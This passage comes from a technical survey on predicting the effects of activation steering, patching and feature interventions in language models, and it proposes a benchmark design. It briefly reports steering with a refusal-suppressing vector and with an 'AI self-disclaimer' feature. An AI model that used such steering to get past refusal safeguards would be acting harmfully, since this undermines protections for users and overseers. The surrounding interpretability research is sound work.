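Morise used the method to control what kind of question Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct asked about a topic, for instance about causes or alternatives. At the best strength, the match with the intended kind scored above 0.9 for four of the seven kinds and between about 0.6 and 0.7 for the other three. Firing rates and weights can therefore be enough to find a vector that works. Morise compared the method with prompting and with another method based on SAE statistics, but not with a learned map, so it's unclear how much the 50,000 measured vectors would have added.

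A language model can also learn from records of interventions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on another input. For example, they ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" but inserted activations from "Rome is the capital of". They trained a copy of the model to predict whether the patch would change the answer, and to what. On new cases, the copy got both parts right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same task and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

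The improvement from training is large, but some of it could come from learning which layers and positions usually matter and combining that with facts such as Rome being in Italy. The predictor also saves no computation here, because running the patch takes a single pass and gives the exact answer.

### Steering with several vectors at once

The linear map predicts that the effect of combining vectors is the sum of their separate effects, apart from the constant b. If that were true, measuring each vector alone would be enough to forecast the effect of every combination.

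Steering vectors can interfere with each other simply because they overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic one. If each vector has length 1, adding the first pair moves the stream only 0.55 units along each direction, which gives too little of both tones. Adding the second pair moves it 1.46 units, which gives too much. One of several remedies in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) is to subtract from one vector its component along the other. The effects of overlapping vectors can still be additive, though, because steering with the expert vector alone would already have shown that it makes answers less concise.

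Effects fail to add up when the model responds nonlinearly. For two pushes αd₁ and βd₂, the leading error of the additive forecast is

αβ d₁ᵀHd₂

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of whatever output is being predicted. This can be large even if the two vectors are perpendicular. If the output is u = xy, and x and y both start at zero, raising either by 1 does nothing, but raising both gives 1.

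Most studies of combined steering measure whether all the intended changes occur, which doesn't separate overlap from interaction. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, report that in earlier work, summing several vectors at one layer mostly failed, while adding two vectors at separate layers succeeded in a small test. They tried the second approach in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, adding each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone.

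Steering towards both another language and shorter answers generally worked less well than asking for both in the prompt, and success varied widely between languages. Combining a language vector with one that suppresses refusals beat prompting in all four models, but prompting is easier to beat here because models often refuse these prompts. Adding all three vectors also beat prompting, with more variation between languages.

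Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular. The language and conciseness vectors were slightly aligned in late layers, and that pair was less reliable. The evidence is thin because they tested only three pairs. Moreover, in the smaller Llama they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14, well before the layers where the alignment appeared.

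Combining several vectors also makes the push longer, which can look like an interaction. In a Llama model, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three nearly perpendicular features at once and damaged 20.8% of answers to unrelated prompts. Suppressing one of the features with the same coefficient damaged none, but the combined push was 1.79 times as long. When they suppressed the single feature with a push of that length, they damaged 12.5% of answers. The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, so most of the apparent interaction may have come from the longer push.

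*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) defines the *SAE Additivity Residual*, which measures how far the combined effects of features depart from the sum of their separate effects. Computing it involves keeping different subsets of a prompt's features, recording the behaviour each time, and fitting the best forecast that only adds up separate effects. The residual is the share of the variance in behaviour that this forecast leaves unexplained. Suppose that either of two features alone raises a score by 2, and that both together also raise it by 2. If all four combinations of keeping and removing the two features are equally common, the residual is one third. It would be zero if both together raised the score by 4.

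### When separate effects don't add up

Interactions also make activation patching results harder to interpret. Researchers usually patch one component at a time and treat the components with the largest effects as responsible for the behaviour. Suppose either of two attention heads can do the same job alone. Disabling one at a time changes nothing, so both look unimportant, but disabling both might lower the score by 10, even though their separate effects add up to 0.

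Kendiukhov measured this gap in single-cell transformers, the kind of model he also tested on gene knockdowns. He compared the total effect with the sum of the individual components' effects and calculated a lower bound on the difference, allowing for measurement error. The bound was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median was 0.725 times the total effect. Interactions of that size could reverse many rankings of components, and allowing for them reduced the share of pairs he could rank with confidence by a factor of ten or more.

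He did not measure the gap in language models, where it could be larger or smaller. Combining many components is also a harder test of additivity than steering with two vectors. Checking for the problem takes only one more intervention, which changes all the components together.

### Forecasts from the first steered tokens

The first few words of a steered answer may also be enough to predict how it will turn out. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. They used 50 prompts, two kinds of steering vector and many strengths to produce about 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled each answer as successful, understeered (the concept was missing) or oversteered (the answer was incoherent). Only 11–23% of answers were successful, depending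 on the model and the kind of vector.

Their predictor lets the steered model write six tokens, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering. It compares the two sets of activations at several layers and positions, for instance by measuring how closely the difference between them aligns with the steering vector. A set of decision trees then predicts the label of the full answer.

They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight and is 1 for a perfect predictor. For difference-of-averages vectors, the score was about 0.8 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of training. For vectors made from a probe's weights, it was 0.65 to 0.69 on those 30 concepts. The predictor recognised oversteering best, and it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for understeering. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters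 of the information it used, and the direction of the change in activations mattered more than its size.

This method predicts the rest of a steered answer from its beginning, so it can't forecast an intervention that nobody has tried. It is still useful for choosing a strength. When Fan and colleagues used the predictor to rank candidate strengths, they found a successful one about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. The predictor needed about 40% as many tokens as a search that tries increasing strengths and stops at the first success, which is a fairer comparison.

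### What the measurements cost and where they apply

To measure the effect of a single feature, Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 texts of 32 tokens. If they did the same for all 50,000 training vectors, the map required about 45 million texts and 1.4 billion tokens, not counting the runs needed to set the steering strengths. The SAE that measured the effects has only 16,384 features, about a third of the number of training vectors, so steering with each feature to learn what it does would have taken less computation. A map is worth the computation if people reuse it often, for vectors outside the dictionary or to design new ones.

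A smaller training set might be enough. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so determining an unrestricted linear map with a constant requires at least 2,305 suitable vectors. Noise raises that number, but assuming a simpler structure for M could greatly lower it.

Such a map doesn't carry over to other layers or models, because the numbers in M refer to one model's residual stream and one SAE's features. Soo and colleagues say that collecting the data takes a long time and must be repeated for each layer. When they wrote, the only public maps were for layer 12 of the two Gemma models. Fan and colleagues' predictor depends less on the particular coordinates because it uses angles and lengths. In Qwen3-1.7B, a version trained on one kind of steering vector kept some of its accuracy on the other kind.

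The map takes no account of the prompt, so its accuracy is also limited when a vector's effects vary between prompts. Chalnev and colleagues got similar steering results when the text began with "Surprisingly," instead of "I think", but both openings leave the model free to write about anything. They tested only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. A map that included the context would need measurements of many vectors in many contexts, so training it would take more steered text.

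## What the cell benchmarks imply for tests of steering

The cell benchmarks showed that a forecast can score well without containing any information about the gene in question. Most steering studies have not checked for this. How much this check matters depends on whether steering interventions share effects, as gene knockdowns do, and on how much the advantages of experimenting on a language model reduce the problem.

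### Effects that many interventions share

Suppose that steering three features changes three later features by (−4, 1, 0), (−4, 0, 1) and (−4, −1, 0). The average effect is (−4, 0, 1/3). Steering a fourth feature then changes the later features by (−4, 0, −1). Used as a forecast of this effect, the average has a cosine of 0.95 and a squared error of 1.8, compared with 17 for a forecast of no change. But almost all of that success comes from the drop of 4 in the first coordinate, which all four features cause. The fourth feature's effect differs from the average only in the last coordinate, where the average has the wrong sign.

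A forecast of (−1, 0, −1) gets the last coordinate exactly right but underestimates the common drop. Its cosine with the true effect is 0.86 and its squared error is 9, so it scores worse on both measures than a forecast of the average effect. Subtracting the average effect from the forecasts and the truth reverses the order. The better-informed forecast then has a cosine of 0.41 with the truth, while the average forecast becomes a vector of zeros.

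Different steering vectors do seem to share some effects. In two examples from Chalnev and colleagues, a vector from a feature for months and a vector from a feature for the word "say" both raised the same SAE feature most. That feature has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. The constant term of their map, which adds the same changes to every forecast, also consists mainly of very common features. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that some of these features respond to incoherent text, which steering with any vector makes more likely.

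Steering along a chosen direction sometimes has less effect than steering along an alternative. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors intended to make a model perform a particular word task with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the four alternatives had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, and three of the alternatives had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared selected SAE features with random active ones on multiple-choice questions. The selected features changed the answers more at some token positions, but at another the random features had a larger effect (0.237 versus 0.154).

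Some downstream features may also change easily, whatever happens upstream. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) intervened on features of single-cell models and compared the results with a co-activation graph. The two analyses had no starting features in common, yet 91–95% of the downstream features they identified were the same. This overlap therefore can't show that co-activation identifies which feature affects which, though the paper treats it as support for co-activation. The overlap would also be expected if the same downstream features respond to almost any upstream change.

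Loss of fluency is the most obvious shared effect, and steering in both directions can partly separate it. Reversing the sign of a small coefficient reverses its effect, but a large coefficient of either sign can damage the text. Half the sum of the two changes is the part that doesn't depend on the sign, and half their difference is the part that reverses with it. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's test of the "AI self-disclaimer" feature, coefficients of +500 and −500 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers by 53.1 and 14.6 percentage points. The sign-independent part is a drop of 33.9 points, and the part that reverses with the sign is 19.3 points. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measures steering effects as the difference between a small positive push and an equal negative one, which cancels the sign-independent part.

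Researchers can also discard runs in which the model breaks down. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) interprets an intervention only if the model still answers "True" or "False" as instructed. This check excludes runs with severe damage, but it doesn't remove milder effects that many vectors share.

### Where a model differs from a cell

A language model can be run on the same context with and without steering, so each context can be its own control, and chance differences between groups can't be mistaken for effects as they can in cells. The advantage is smaller for generated text, because sampling makes answers vary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids this variation by always choosing the most likely token, and runs the model at zero steering strength to check for other differences. Chalnev and colleagues compared steered texts with separately generated unsteered ones. If the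 same unsteered texts are used for many vectors, any peculiarity in them will make those vectors' effects look alike, much as shared control cells do.

The absence of measurement noise removes one reason the mean was hard to beat. But when the target is a feature's average effect, variation between contexts can still act as noise, so a test with few contexts could repeat the biologists' problem with noisy measurements. Suppose each effect has length 1 and their average has length 0.2, roughly the stability of the features Duan steered in Gemma and Llama. The variance around the average is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Averaging over 48 contexts leaves an expected squared error of 0.96/48 = 0.02, half the average's squared length of 0.04. With 500 contexts, the error falls to about 5% of that squared length.

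The largest difference from cells is that a model's weights are known, so one can compute the Jacobian. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used gradients to forecast how larger interventions would change a single output. On interventions held out of the fit, the forecasts had an R² of 0.818. Multiplying all the forecasts by one fitted number raised R² to 0.960, close to the 0.969 of a map estimated from the interventions themselves, so most of the error was in the forecasts' overall scale. A fair test of the Jacobian should include the same correction, fitted on a few measured interventions.

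The cell benchmarks are therefore most useful for tests of steering as a warning about scoring and baselines. They give less reason to expect every predictor of steering effects to do poorly, because a regression can use the residual stream at every position, whereas cell biologists can't measure many of the influences on a gene.

### The mean baseline on steering effects

Only Ong and colleagues appear to have compared forecasts of steering with the mean effect of other interventions. Their mean baseline predicts that steering one behaviour will change each other behaviour by the average amount it changed when they steered the rest.

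The table gives the Spearman correlation between forecast and measured profiles of side effects, averaged over the steered behaviours. It covers only behaviours that their own probes could detect reliably, which number 37 to 46 per model.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance in unsteered text | 0.129 | 0.083 | 0.193 |
| Regression on unsteered text (their method) | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
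| Mean effect of other interventions | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Estimated limit from repeating the measurement | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The first two rows test the central distinction of the linear theory. As the penalty in ridge regression grows without limit, the forecasts become proportional to the plain covariances, which rank the targets for a given steering direction exactly as the misleading observational slope does. A regression that controls for the other directions in the activations did two to five times as well as covariance alone, which did worse than the mean baseline in both Gemma models.

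The regression's lead over the mean depends partly on which behaviours Ong and colleagues score. When they included all 67, the regression scored slightly lower than the mean in Gemma-3-4B (0.221 against 0.257) but higher in Gemma-3-12B (0.299 against 0.211) and Qwen (0.267 against 0.147). After they removed each target's average effect, the regression still scored 0.187 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.256 in Qwen, so most of its success was specific to the behaviour they steered.

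The mean was much better than the regression at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most affected, 42–54% were in the top tenth by measured size, compared with 25–34% for the regression. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34–49% of the variation in effect size, while the choice of steered behaviour explained only 5–15%.

The main pattern that the interventions share is a shift between elaborate and terse answers. The shift can be in either direction, so it partly cancels in an average, which is why the mean did poorly on the full profiles. Subtracting the mean therefore leaves some of the shared pattern in place. When Ong and colleagues removed the pattern itself, 80–85% of the significant side effects kept their direction.

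Steering along random directions changed the judged scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. This control was small, but it suggests the shared pattern isn't just a general response to disturbance. Ong and colleagues limited the steering strength to keep the text coherent, so loss of fluency would probably matter more at higher strengths.

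This is the best available evidence that data gathered without steering can forecast a profile of effects, though the forecasts fall well short of the estimated limit. Most of the shortfall in the Gemma models, and all of it in Qwen, came from the probes that detect behaviours. Even when Ong and colleagues gave these probes the real change in activations after steering, the scores were only 0.327, 0.447 and 0.343. The study concerns scores for behaviours, so it doesn't show how well this approach would predict the effects of SAE features on one another. It also doesn't compare the regression with the Jacobian.

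### A test that would answer the question

A suitable test could use an open model with SAEs at two layers. The experimenters would steer about 1,000 features from the earlier SAE and record the change in every feature of the later SAE and in the logits. They would hold out whole features, so that no predictor trains on any effect of steering the features it is tested on. Features with nearly the same decoder direction should be on the same side of the split, because a predictor could otherwise copy a held-out feature's effects from a near-duplicate in the training set.

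Experimenters should steer each feature in several hundred contexts, some where it is active and some where it is not, using at least three strengths in each direction. The weakest would test the first-order approximation, and the strongest should visibly change what the model writes. They should add the steering vector to the original activation, because this keeps the SAE's error out of the measured effect, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

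Testing 1,000 features in 500 contexts, at three strengths and in two directions, takes 3 million steered passes. At 48 tokens each, that is 144 million tokens, which take about four times as much computation as repeating Duan's measurements for a whole Gemma dictionary.

The test should compare at least these predictors:

| Predictor | How to compute it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
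| No change | Forecast zero everywhere | Whether a forecast is better than none |
| Mean effect | Average the effects of the training features | How much the interventions have in common |
| Own tendency to change | Measure how much each later feature varies in ordinary text | Whether some later features simply change easily |
| Correlation | Take the slope of each later feature on the steered one | What pairwise dependence adds |
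| Full regression | Regress later features on the whole residual vector, then apply the decoder direction | Whether ordinary text reveals the separate effects |
| Jacobian | Differentiate the model and fit one overall scale | How far a linear forecast from the weights can go |
| Learned map | Fit a linear map to the training features' effects | What measured interventions add |

A later feature's own tendency to change corresponds to the gene-level statistics that outperformed correlation in cells. It predicts the size of a change but not its direction, so its score should ignore sign. The tests should include two versions of the Jacobian, one averaged over ordinary contexts and one computed for each test context. If full regression matched the averaged version, ordinary text would contain nearly all the information that a linear forecast could use while ignoring context. If the version computed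 for each context did much better than both, variation between contexts would be the main obstacle.

The main score should measure agreement after subtracting the average effect of the training features, excluding all test features, from both the forecast and the measurement. After centring, the mean baseline of Ong and colleagues scored exactly −1, because omitting a behaviour with an unusually large effect lowers the average of the rest. This score is an arithmetical artefact and doesn't reflect the baseline's quality. A second score should also remove the main shared pattern, and a third should measure whether each forecast resembles its own feature's effect more than it resembles the effects of other held-out features.

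Raw scores are hard to interpret, so the test should put them on a scale between two controls:

scaled score = (forecast − random) / (repeat − random)

Here "random" is the score from using the effect of another, randomly chosen feature as the forecast, and "repeat" is the score from measuring the same feature on fresh contexts. If these are 0.05 and 0.65, a forecast that scores 0.35 is halfway between them, or 0.5 on a scale where random is 0 and repeat is 1. A forecast that uses the test context could exceed 1 on this scale, because the repeat measures only the feature's average effect.

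Errors in individual contexts also matter if someone will use the forecasts to choose an intervention. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) forecast the effects of removing groups of attention heads from GPT-2-small, then chose groups that should lower a logit difference by 1. Groups chosen using forecasts of the average effect missed the target by 1.093 on average, while removing nothing would have missed it by 1. A group can have the right average effect and still miss on every prompt. For example, if it lowers the difference by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest, it misses by 1 each time. Choosing groups using forecasts of the expected miss itself reduced the average miss to 0.891.

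### How the existing studies compare

The table covers the main attempts to forecast the effects of interventions on language models. Its last column lists only baselines from the proposed test.

| Study | What it forecasts | Tested on new interventions | Full vector of effects | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Effects of removing a feature on later features | Yes | Yes | None |
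| Arad and colleagues | Whether a feature will steer, from one steered pass | Yes | No | None |
| Braun and colleagues | How reliably a behaviour will steer | Correlations only | No | None |
| Chalnev and colleagues | Changes in 16,384 features | Only by using the map to steer | Yes | None |
| Cho and colleagues | Which features will improve a benchmark score | New questions, same features | No | No change |
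| Duan | Stability and collateral spread | Yes | No | Average, through R² |
| Erramilli, on gradients | Change in one output | Yes | No | Jacobian, learned map |
| Erramilli, on removing heads | Change in one output | New combinations of the same heads | No | No change |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether a steered answer will succeed | Yes, 30 concepts | No | None |
| Goel and colleagues | Which similar feature will change an answer | Yes | No | None |
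| Khan and colleagues | Strength needed to raise refusals | Yes | No | Average, through R² |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | Whether a patch changes an answer, and to what | Yes | No | None |
| Morise | Changes in features' firing rates | Only by using the forecasts to steer | Yes | None |
| Ong and colleagues | Changes in 67 behaviours | Yes | Yes, of behaviours | Mean effect, covariance, regression |

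When the forecast is a single number, R² already compares it with the average. Duan's statistics predicted better than the average in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, and those of Khan and colleagues barely did so in their better settings. None of the four studies that forecast a full vector compares observed dependence, the Jacobian and a learned map on the same interventions.

Studies of how well whole behaviours can be steered also predict single numbers, and their success can depend on which statistic they use to make the prediction. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between steering success and the size of the difference between positive and negative activations. Braun and colleagues found that a measure that divides this difference by the spread of the activations did predict reliability.

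### Why not simply steer?

The strongest objection to this line of research is that intervening on a model takes so little computation that nobody needs to predict the effects from observation. This is true for a single feature in a known context, and the proposed test itself relies on millions of steered passes.

Testing combinations exhaustively takes far more computation. Ong and colleagues used 1,920 answers per steered behaviour, with four samples for each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths. Their 67 behaviours form 2,211 pairs. Testing each pair at all 25 combinations of strengths would take about 21 million answers, or roughly 30,000 to 35,000 GPU-hours at the rate they report. A large laboratory could run that for one model. Testing every pair in a dictionary of 16,384 features would mean processing some 80 trillion tokens, even with only a single 48-token pass for each of 500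 contexts at each of 25 combinations of strengths.

These results are a reason to predict the effects of steering, but not necessarily from correlations. One can instead measure the effect of each feature alone and add the effects, as in the best simple forecast for pairs of genes. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli found that an additive map had an R² of 0.983 on combined interventions affecting refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, and that including pairwise terms did not detectably improve it. In GPT-2-small, where some attention heads compensate for the loss of others, including terms for interactions between groups of heads reduced the error from 0.486 to 0.395. To be useful for pairs, a method based on observed dependence between features would have to predict such departures from additivity.

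For contexts that nobody has tested, the main alternative to regression is the Jacobian. Computing the full Jacobian for one context in Gemma-2-2B takes 2,304 derivative calculations, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and covers every steering direction. Regression doesn't need these calculations for each new context, so it could be worth using even if it were somewhat less accurate, provided its forecasts remained good at steering strengths that change the model's behaviour.
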